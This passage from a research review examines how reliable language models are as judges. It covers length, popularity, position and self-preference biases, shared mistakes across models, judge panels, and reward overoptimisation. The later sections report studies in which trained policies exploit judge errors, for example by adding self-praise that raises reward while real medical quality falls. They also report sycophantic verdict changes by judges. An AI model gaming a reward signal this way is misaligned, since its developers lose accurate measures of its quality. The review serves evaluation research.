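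A correlation this close to zero is also a little suspicious. People often choose the longer of two chatbot answers, and these judges mostly agree with people on MT-Bench, so the judges should show some of the same preference. MT-Bench may be unusual in this respect, or the calculation may have hidden the effect.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by testing both padded answers and answers with the end cut off. A judge that selects only for length should prefer the padded version to the original, and the original to the shortened one. A judge that selects for quality should also prefer the original to the shortened version, but it shouldn't reward padding. Three of the five judges favoured padding, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44 where 0 is neutral, but they chose the complete answer over the shortened one in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude slightly penalised padding,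 at −0.12, and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

The bias has also reversed in some models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) made correct answers to mathematics questions wordier. An older reward model gave the wordy versions higher scores, while some of the best current ones overcorrected and scored them lower.

The low correlation is reassuring for someone comparing ordinary chatbots. A developer who trains a policy on the judge's verdicts has more reason to look at the padding tests, because the policy could learn to pad its answers.

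### Popularity, authority and distraction

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning-trained judges with ordinary models from the same families. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B, a Llama model trained to reason like R1, with Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o served as a further comparison. The judges chose between answers in four preference datasets and picked from ten options on exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The table shows how many points of accuracy they lost:

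| Change | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-70B (reasons) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that most people prefer the wrong answer (average of four preference datasets) | 36.5 | 27.8 | 32.5 | 20.5 |
| Cite an authority for a wrong answer (average of four exam subjects) | 13.8 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 11.3 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence to the better answer (Emerton, a preference dataset) | 20 | 4 | 30 | 12 |

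The reasoning models were clearly harder to distract. They also lost less accuracy to false claims of popularity in seven of the eight comparisons on preference data, although Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to such claims. The effect on them was still large, with R1's accuracy falling from 73% to 37% on Emerton. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers, lost only about 7 points on average, so something else in a model's training can matter more than reasoning. On exam questions, claims of popularity had little effect on any model's average accuracy.

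Citing a false authority had mixed effects. On exam questions, R1 lost half as much accuracy as V3, but R1-70B lost more than the Llama model it came from. On preference data, citing an authority for the worse answer made little difference and sometimes raised accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation prompts a judge to check more carefully, but the result could also be noise. R1-70B's accuracy on unaltered mathematics questions ranged from 37% to 57% across their four experiments, and they report no rerun baseline, so differences of a few points mean very little.

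Wang and colleagues say that reasoning itself makes models prefer the later answer. On Emerton, R1 was right 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first. They suspect that these models learn from texts in which reasoning leads up to a conclusion, and so treat whatever comes last as better thought out. To test this, they separated the two answers with a short phrase that imitates thinking aloud, and the DeepSeek models chose the later answer more often. They call this effect superficial reflection bias.

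The study's own data make it doubtful that reasoning is the cause. DeepSeek-V3 reacted similarly to the phrase, and its preference for the later answer was much stronger than R1's (93% against 39% on Emerton). The preference seems to come from something the DeepSeek models share, and reasoning training may well have weakened that preference. On chemistry questions, R1 was right 92% of the time when the correct option came first and 91% when it came last, compared with 57% and 37% for V3.

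They then tried three remedies: a prompt that warns the judge about specific biases, a prompt that asks it to check itself for bias, and five solved examples for each bias. The table gives average accuracy for all five models, on one preference dataset and on chemistry:

| Test | No remedy | Warning | Self-check | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False popularity, preferences | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
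| False popularity, chemistry | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| False authority, preferences | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| False authority, chemistry | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |
| Better answer first, preferences | 70% | 68% | 69% | 65% |
| Better answer second, preferences | 74% | 74% | 78% | 69% |

Nothing reliably fixed position bias, and results for distraction varied widely between models. Solved examples appeared to work best against false popularity, but the judges' 74% score was suspiciously higher than the 64% they had scored before any false claim was added. The majority always favoured the wrong answer in the experiment, and also does so in the published example, so the judges may have learned to pick the answer the majority rejects. A fairer test would make the majority right half the time. The self-check doesn't have this problem, and it raised R1's accuracy on chemistry from 81% to 92%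 under false popularity.

R1 dates from January 2025, and current reasoning models may behave quite differently. The study is therefore better evidence that reasoning doesn't automatically remove these biases than it is of their current size.

### More persuasive advocates

The strength of an argument should matter to a court, but the outcome of a case shouldn't depend too heavily on who argues it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judge configurations, which varied in model size and in how much they reasoned, then decided each case after reading one argument per side, each written by a different advocate.

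The advocates argued for randomly chosen sides, so each should win about half its cases if the quality of its arguments has no effect. Suttle and Lillis measure a judge's persuadability as the distance between an advocate's win rate and 50%. If one advocate wins 75% of its cases against another, the judge scores 0.25. Averaged over all pairings, judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. In the most lopsided pairings, it won 63% to 91% of the time.

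Neither larger size nor more reasoning reliably made judges less persuadable. Larger closed models were mostly less persuadable than smaller ones from the same family, but Qwen3 32B was more persuadable than Qwen3 8B. More reasoning lowered persuadability in five of six comparisons among large closed models but often raised it among small ones. Only one of these differences from reasoning was statistically significant. Every prompt asked the judge to think step by step, so the study compares more reasoning with less, rather than with none.

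A low persuadability score can mean that a judge reaches its verdict independently, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but reversing the order of the parties changed its verdict in 58% of cases, making it no more consistent than a coin flip. With medium reasoning, that figure fell to 31% and its persuadability rose from about 0.09 to 0.135, probably because it got better at evaluating the arguments. Order changed between 11% and 38% of the other judges' verdicts, and more reasoning slightly raised the figure in seven of the ten comparisons.

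It's also unclear whether the judge models were responding to legal quality. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them. The judge models consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them last.

Suttle and Lillis tested how independent each judge's verdicts were by having it decide cases from the facts alone and then showing it an argument for the other side. The large closed models changed their verdicts in 7% to 19% of cases. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict in 82%, which confirms that its low score didn't reflect independence. Size explains these differences poorly, because DeepSeek's models and Qwen3 32B, which the study also counts as large, changed their verdicts in 74% to 93% of cases.

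How the argument is presented also affects how often a judge changes its verdict. When the prompt presented the argument as a user's reply to the judge's earlier verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget changed its verdict in 55% of cases instead of 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1, however, changed its verdict less often. For judges like Claude Sonnet 4.5, developers testing a verdict against an objection should put the objection in a fresh prompt.

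## Self-preference and mistakes that models share

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own answer, is harder to measure than position or length bias. A researcher can test for position bias by swapping two answers and for length bias by padding one of them, but can't change who wrote an answer without changing the answer. A strong model that picks its own answer over a weak model's is usually right, so a high rate of choosing itself doesn't show bias until somebody checks which answer was better.

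*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+), for which the researchers checked answers by running the code. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families answered the questions. Each judge then compared its own answers with those of the same seven rival models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw every pair in both orders and gave their verdicts without reasoning.

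Models that solved more of the questions were also better judges of them, with correlations of 0.80 on mathematics, 0.71 on knowledge and 0.90 on code. They also chose their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. When only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer, it was right 97% of the time on mathematics, 84% on knowledge and 85% on code.

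### When the judge's own answer is wrong

The picture looks worse for the cases in which the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right. The table shows how often some of the judges chose their own answer anyway:

| Judge | Judging accuracy, mathematics | Own wrong answer chosen, mathematics | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.1% | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.8% | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
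| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.4% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.8% | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models show more harmful self-preference when they err. That holds for Qwen2.5, and for Llama on knowledge questions. But Llama's rate of harmful self-preference on mathematics barely changes between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and the larger Gemma does no worse than the smaller one on knowledge and code.

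The 86% for Qwen2.5 72B is also less reliable than it looks, because it is an unweighted average over the seven rivals. The judge chose its own wrong answer 100% of the time against five of them, but only 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. A model that solves most of the problems seldom fails where a much weaker one succeeds, so each 100% figure probably comes from only a few cases. The Phi-3.5 figure may come from none, because another table in the same paper shows that all of the judge's self-preferences against Phi-3.5 were correct.

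The weaker rivals may also have been right for bad reasons. On a multiple-choice question, a 1-billion-parameter model can pick the correct letter by luck and write a muddled explanation for it. A judge that prefers its own clearer but wrong answer has made an error, but not necessarily because the answer is its own. On knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer 100% of the time against Llama 3.2 1B and 21% against GPT-4o.

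The small judges' scores should be compared with what guessing would produce. Qwen2.5 3B chose its own answer in under 2% of all mathematics comparisons because most ended in a tie, so the 57.5% in the table almost certainly leaves ties out or breaks them somehow. A judge that guessed would then score about 50%. Part of the apparent rise with size may therefore reflect a shift from guessing to definite but mistaken judgments.

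A judge that chooses its own answer in a larger share of the cases where it is wrong can still give fewer harmful verdicts overall, because it is wrong less often. Suppose the rival is right whenever the judge is wrong. A weak judge that gets 50% of the questions wrong, and chooses its own wrong answer in half of those cases, gives a harmful verdict on 25% of all questions. A strong judge that gets 20% wrong, and chooses its own answer in 86% of those cases, does so on about 17%. The strong judge is therefore better for ranking chatbots, but it catches only 14% of its own mistakes, which matters to someone who wants a model to check its own work.

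### Reasoning about one's own answer

Chen and colleagues then let some of the judges reason before the verdict. Short reasoning came from the same model with a step-by-step prompt. For long reasoning they used versions of the models that had been trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table again shows how often the judge chose its own wrong answer:

| Judge and subject | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
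|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, mathematics | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, knowledge | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, code | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge | 73.4% | 68.5% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, code | 44.1% | 34.8% | 8.6% |

Reasoning helped every judge tested with it, but it helped least on knowledge questions, where there is little to work out. The study did not test reasoning on Qwen2.5 72B, so it doesn't show how far that model's 86% would fall. The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is cleaner because the weights and the answers are the same. The long-reasoning models wrote new answers and so made different mistakes, some of which may have been easier to spot.

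*Beyond the Surface* found self-preference in reasoning-trained judges too. It compares the scores a judge gives its own responses with the verdicts of other strong models.

### Bias or a mistaken belief

A judge can choose its own wrong answer without favouring itself. If it wrongly calculates the jacket's original price as 96 dollars, it will prefer an answer that gives 96 dollars, whoever wrote it, and its own answer will naturally contain the same mistake. A strong model's remaining mistakes also fall on harder questions, where any judge of similar ability would have difficulty.

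Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took the cases in which the judge's answer was worse than the rival's, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. The question stayed just as hard, but the judge no longer had an answer of its own to prefer. The difference between how often the judge chose its own worse answer and how often it chose the other model's is the part of self-preference that depends on the judge having written the answer.

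The control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference across four earlier experiments that they repeated, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In an early experiment on news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had seemed to favour their own work. With the control, both were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's.

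The largest judges differed from the average, though. For Qwen2.5 72B on mathematics, Roytburg and colleagues put the probability of choosing its own wrong answer at 54%. This is lower than 86%, probably because they used the judge's probabilities instead of its final verdicts and did not weight every rival equally. The judge chose another model's wrong answer about 34% of the time, which leaves an excess of 20 points, based on only 20 examples. On knowledge questions, with 50 examples, the excess was 19 points, and for Llama 3.3 70B it was 23.

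The clearest view of size comes from open-ended questions, on which three other models decided by majority which answer was better. Six sizes of Qwen2.5 compared their own answers with those of one rival, Llama 3.1 70B:

| Judge | Chose its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
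| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge performs close to chance and shows no self-preference. The largest endorses inferior answers less than half as often, but it is about twice as likely to endorse one if it wrote the answer itself. Larger judges are therefore more reliable here overall, but a larger share of their remaining error is real self-preference.

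The control is imperfect because the substitute answers come from whichever models also failed the question. For a strong judge, those will often be weaker models, whose mistakes may be more obvious. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, and separately by keeping only models of similar ability. Both checks gave results consistent with the main ones, though with more uncertainty. The test still can't show why the excess exists. The judge might recognise its own writing in some sense, or whatever led it to produce an argument might also lead it to rate that argument highly.

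When they repeated the test with step-by-step reasoning, the excess shrank for some judges but seemed to grow for the Qwen models, and it tended to rise on knowledge questions. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' findings, because reasoning can reduce wrong verdicts on all models' answers and still leave a gap between the judge's own mistakes and other models' mistakes.

### Answers of equal quality

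All these judges date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on pairs of equally good answers. The researchers had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers, and its choice counted only if it was the same in both orders. The researchers measured self-preference as the rate at which a model chose its own answer minus the rate at which it chose a given answer when comparing equal answers from other models.

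Eight models clearly favoured their own answers, nine leaned against them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, 31 points above its baseline of 43%. DeepSeek V3.2 was 23 points above its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19% of pairs, 23 points below its baseline of 42%. The researchers found no clear link between a model's bias and the quality of its answers.

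Some of this may be a matter of taste. A model that writes short bulleted answers may prefer them, and the baseline can't remove that preference because it measures only how firmly the model chooses between answers it didn't write. The answers are also "equal" only according to two particular judges. When three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, in cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, their groupings matched the automatic ones for 80% of pairs.

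The study provides little evidence about reasoning-trained judges. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking picked the better answer only 55% and 51% of the time even when the two scores were at least 2.5 points apart, which is implausibly low for such capable models. The prompt required a single-letter answer, which may not have suited them. The two versions of Qwen3 235B worked properly, with an excess of 12 points for the thinking version and 9 for the ordinary one.

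The researchers also tried to reduce the bias in four models that strongly favoured their own answers. Asking the judge for an explanation first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Asking it to pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Many leaderboards use a simpler remedy, which is a judge that did not write any of the answers. This removes self-preference by definition, but the new judge may make the same mistakes as the old one.

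### How to measure shared mistakes

Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. A useful measure of similarity has to subtract that. The standard one is error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took from research on image recognition. If two models have accuracies *a* and *b* and their mistakes are independent, the share of questions on which they are both right or both wrong is

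expected = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Error consistency, *k*, is Cohen's kappa with this figure as the agreement expected by chance.

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both will be wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, *k* is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. Both models are then wrong on 5% of questions instead of 1%, which is half of each model's mistakes.

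Error consistency treats two models that give different wrong answers as if they agreed, and it ignores how confident they were. Goel and colleagues changed both in a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). For each multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and add up the products. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. Suppose a question has four options and each model puts 0.7 on one wrong option and 0.1 on each of the others. If they favour the same wrong option, the sum is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. If they favour different ones, it is 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.16.

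The expected agreement changes as well. If *p* and *r* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and every question has *n* options, then

expected = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*n* − 1)

CAPA divides by *n* − 1 because it assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. It then puts the observed and expected agreement into the same kappa formula. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would.

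### Judges favour models that share their mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and similarity to the judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

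In one example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version the order was reversed, with 41% for Qwen2.5 7B and 51% for Llama 3.1 70B.

More accurate models tend to be more similar to a strong judge, so Goel and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model being marked, controlling for accuracy. The correlation was still positive and statistically significant for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. It fell with size in two families, from 0.60 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge to 0.42 for the 72-billion-parameter one, and from 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B. It was 0.65 for both Gemma judges. Larger judges' marks also followed accuracy more closely. Size therefore reduces this bias in most of the available comparisons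 but doesn't remove it.

The researchers call it affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer applicants with similar skills. A simpler mechanism than favouritism would produce the same result. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it will pass a wrong answer that matches its own mistake and may fail a correct one. *No Free Labels* found the same thing when GPT-4o graded with its own wrong answers as references. This benefits any model that makes the same mistakes as the judge, including models from other companies.

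Shared mistakes also limit how much one model can learn from another's labels, because a teacher can't correct mistakes it makes itself. On 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four smaller models that had specialised in the task. On average, the larger models started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points, ending above their teachers. They gained more when their mistakes initially differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

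### Do better models make the same mistakes?

The most worrying result in the study is that more accurate models were more similar to each other. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and calculated how similar each model was to models from other developers in its group. The trend appeared on both test sets. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, a developer who replaces both policy and judge with better models will get fewer mistakes, but the judge will miss a larger share of those that remain.

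CAPA may exaggerate the trend because it depends on the models' confidence. Two identical copies of a model that always puts a probability of 0.7 on one of two options and is right 70% of the time have a CAPA of only 0.14, although they never disagree. If the model instead puts 0.9 on its choice and is right 90% of the time, the CAPA is 0.39. Better models are usually more confident, and instruction tuning increases confidence further, so CAPA could rise even if the overlap in their mistakes stayed the same. Goel and colleagues report that other measures of similarity gave consistent trends, though less clearly, so confidence probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but its size is uncertain.

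Faulty answer keys could also contribute. When the key is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong for the same answer, and such questions become a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. All of this concerns answers to exam questions, and two models that fail on the same problems could still make different mistakes when they compare essays.

Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, provide some evidence on more subjective judgements. They collected over 600 emails that people and models had written to handle awkward situations at a fictional company, and had ten judges decide whether each email achieved its purpose. Larger judges agreed with each other more than smaller ones did. The most capable reached about 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

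Larger judges also preferred more tactful emails. One task was to refuse a new employee a private office, and the smaller judges liked emails that reminded the employee of his higher salary. The larger judges and the researchers disliked those emails. In that case, the larger judges seem to agree because they have better judgement. But there is no answer key for these emails, so the study can't show whether larger judges agree more because they are more competent or because their tastes are more alike. A developer who sees two judges agree on work like this can't tell which is the reason either.

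### Panels of judges

Taking the majority vote of several judges can correct one judge's mistakes, but how much it helps depends almost entirely on whether the judges make the same mistakes. In their comparison of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, Yang and colleagues measured this with the error correlation ρ, which is 0 if knowing that one vote is wrong doesn't help predict whether the next vote on the same question is wrong, and 1 if all votes on a question are right or wrong together.

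Their formula treats every question as having its own probability *q* that a vote on it will be right. Across questions, *q* follows a beta distribution whose average is the judge's accuracy *p*. Its shape depends on two numbers:

α = *ps* and β = (1 − *p*)*s*, where *s* = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is small, *q* is close to *p* on every question. When ρ is large, *q* is close to 1 on most questions and close to 0 on the rest, so further votes repeat the first one. The probability that exactly *k* of *K* votes are right is

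P(*k*) = C(*K*, *k*) × B(α + *k*, β + *K* − *k*) / B(α, β)

where C(*K*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* votes out of *K*, and B is the beta function. Adding up P(*k*) for every *k* above *K*/2 gives the accuracy of the majority.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and exactly two on 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If ρ is 0.5 instead, then *s* is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. All three are then right on 67.2% of questions and exactly two on 14.4%, so the majority is right on 81.6%. The two extra judges improve on a single judge by 1.6 points instead of 9.6. Eleven independent judges would reach 98.8%, but with ρ at 0.5 adding more judges hardly helps, and even an unlimited number would reach only about 83%.

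Yang and colleagues first built panels by sampling one judge several times. On LLMBar, the test of instruction following, the correlation ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax. Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The high correlations for Qwen3 also explain why Jayarao and colleagues gained less than a point from pooling three verdicts of a Qwen3 judge.

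The formula for independent votes missed the panels' real accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, while the beta-binomial formula missed by 0.8 and 0.4. The beta-binomial formula fit well partly because the researchers estimated ρ from the same votes whose majority they then predicted. A developer would have to estimate ρ from one labelled sample, and the estimate might not hold for new questions.

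Panels that mixed judges from different model families were also less accurate than independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been. This fits the finding that models from different developers make similar mistakes, though all members saw the same prompt, which may have caused some of the shared errors. Even if its members are independent, a mixed panel can be less accurate than its best judge. For example, the majority vote of three independent judges with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% is right only 86.8% of the time.

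Letting judges argue seemed to help more than letting them vote. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges exchange up to three rounds of rebuttals, and pairing Qwen3 4B with the stronger GLM-5.1 raised accuracy by 24 points from the first round to the last. But the pair ended at 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The first-round accuracy may also have been too low, because the software recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't track how often this happened.

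Correlated mistakes do the most damage when a developer treats a unanimous panel as proof. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict on a choice between two answers is wrong about 1.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 11.6% of the time. The correlated panel is also unanimous more often, on 76% of questions instead of 52%, so it looks more dependable to a developer who has no labels to check it against.

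## What happens when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts

A rare error hardly affects a judge's accuracy on a test set, but it can dominate the outcome once somebody selects answers by the judge's score. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a feature unrelated to quality, and the judge always ranks an answer with that feature first. In a test set of paired answers, about 2% of pairs contain exactly one such answer. That answer is the better one half the time, so half of the judge's verdicts on these pairs are still right. The error therefore lowers the judge's accuracy by about 1 point, or three to four verdicts on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench.

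Suppose a developer samples *n* answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n*. The chance that at least one answer has the feature is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for 16 samples, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256. With 256 samples, the judge picks almost every answer because of a feature that barely affected the test results.

Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes how common the feature is. In group relative policy optimisation, the algorithm that trained some of the reasoning judges, the policy might write eight answers per prompt. At first only 7.7% of these groups contain an answer with the feature. But if that answer gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, its advantage is +2.65, so the update strongly reinforces it. The error can then grow in a way that random errors can't, because the feature appears in 34% of groups once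 5% of answers have it, and in 83% once 20% do.

Training also involves far more answers than a test set does. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a full training run samples over a million answers, while the test of their judges used 738. A feature found in one in 10,000 answers would appear more than a hundred times in training but probably not at all in the test.

### Planting an error on purpose

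Nobody has a full list of a real judge's errors, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding errors themselves. A Qwen3.5 judge with 27 billion parameters scored answers against a rubric. A second judge, using the same model, added a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise similar to the "I have double-checked this result" line in the jacket example. The researchers used the score without the bonus to measure quality.

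The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on instruction following and on medical questions, with one feature per run. The policy found the feature in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. After that, its reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. They think the features in the other two runs were too rare in those subjects for the policy to find in time.

The policy found a feature sooner if it tended to accompany good answers. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is the odds of seeing the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds in an unsuccessful one. On instruction following, a feature with a ratio of 1.09 took 116 steps to find and one with a ratio of 0.53 took 478. This is probably because ordinary learning makes such features more common as a side effect. That is a problem for developers, because errors that accompany good answers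 are also the hardest to notice.

The damage could be large. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the untrained policy scored 42.8. Training without a planted error raised that to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was big and consistent, so a policy would probably find a subtler error more slowly than in these runs. Gupta and Joshi also point out that an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six runs that went wrong.

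### Real quality rises and then falls

The classic measurements of this effect are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring real quality throughout training would have taken too many human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, much as later work uses a reference judge. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each model.

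They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more probable the new policy's answers are under the new policy than under the old one, on a logarithmic scale. For best-of-*n* it has a simple formula, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 3.2 for 64 samples and 4.5 for 256. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the true reward *R* followed these two curves:

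best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The coefficient α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. In the best-of-*n* formula, true reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

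Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so a larger reward model let the policy go further before the decline but hardly changed how fast it improved at first. The peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), which is very sensitive to β. With α at 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.4 to 1.8. The curve still turns down eventually for any β above zero.

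Gao and colleagues' explanation of the two coefficients comes close to the distinction between noise and systematic error. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting on the score wastes some effort on lucky answers, but true quality still rises. The share of the gain that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

so if the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is real. They link this loss to α. Noise of this kind can't make true quality fall, so the decline must have another cause. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops working.

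A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but its true reward peaked at about the same distance from its starting point. A KL penalty, which reduces the policy's reward as it moves away from that starting point, had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. The researchers warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

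More labels from the same source help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of labelled comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Their measurements fit this closely. If labels are the limiting factor, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. The theory also assumes that labels are correct apart from random noise, so a judge's systematic errors would come on top of this limit.

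### Larger judges and reasoning judges

Gao and colleagues' reward models gave a number without reasoning. Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with modern judges, including ones that reason. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, which gave a higher reward the closer their score was to the reference judge's.

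Each judge was then used to train three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and the reference judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 prompts not used in its training.

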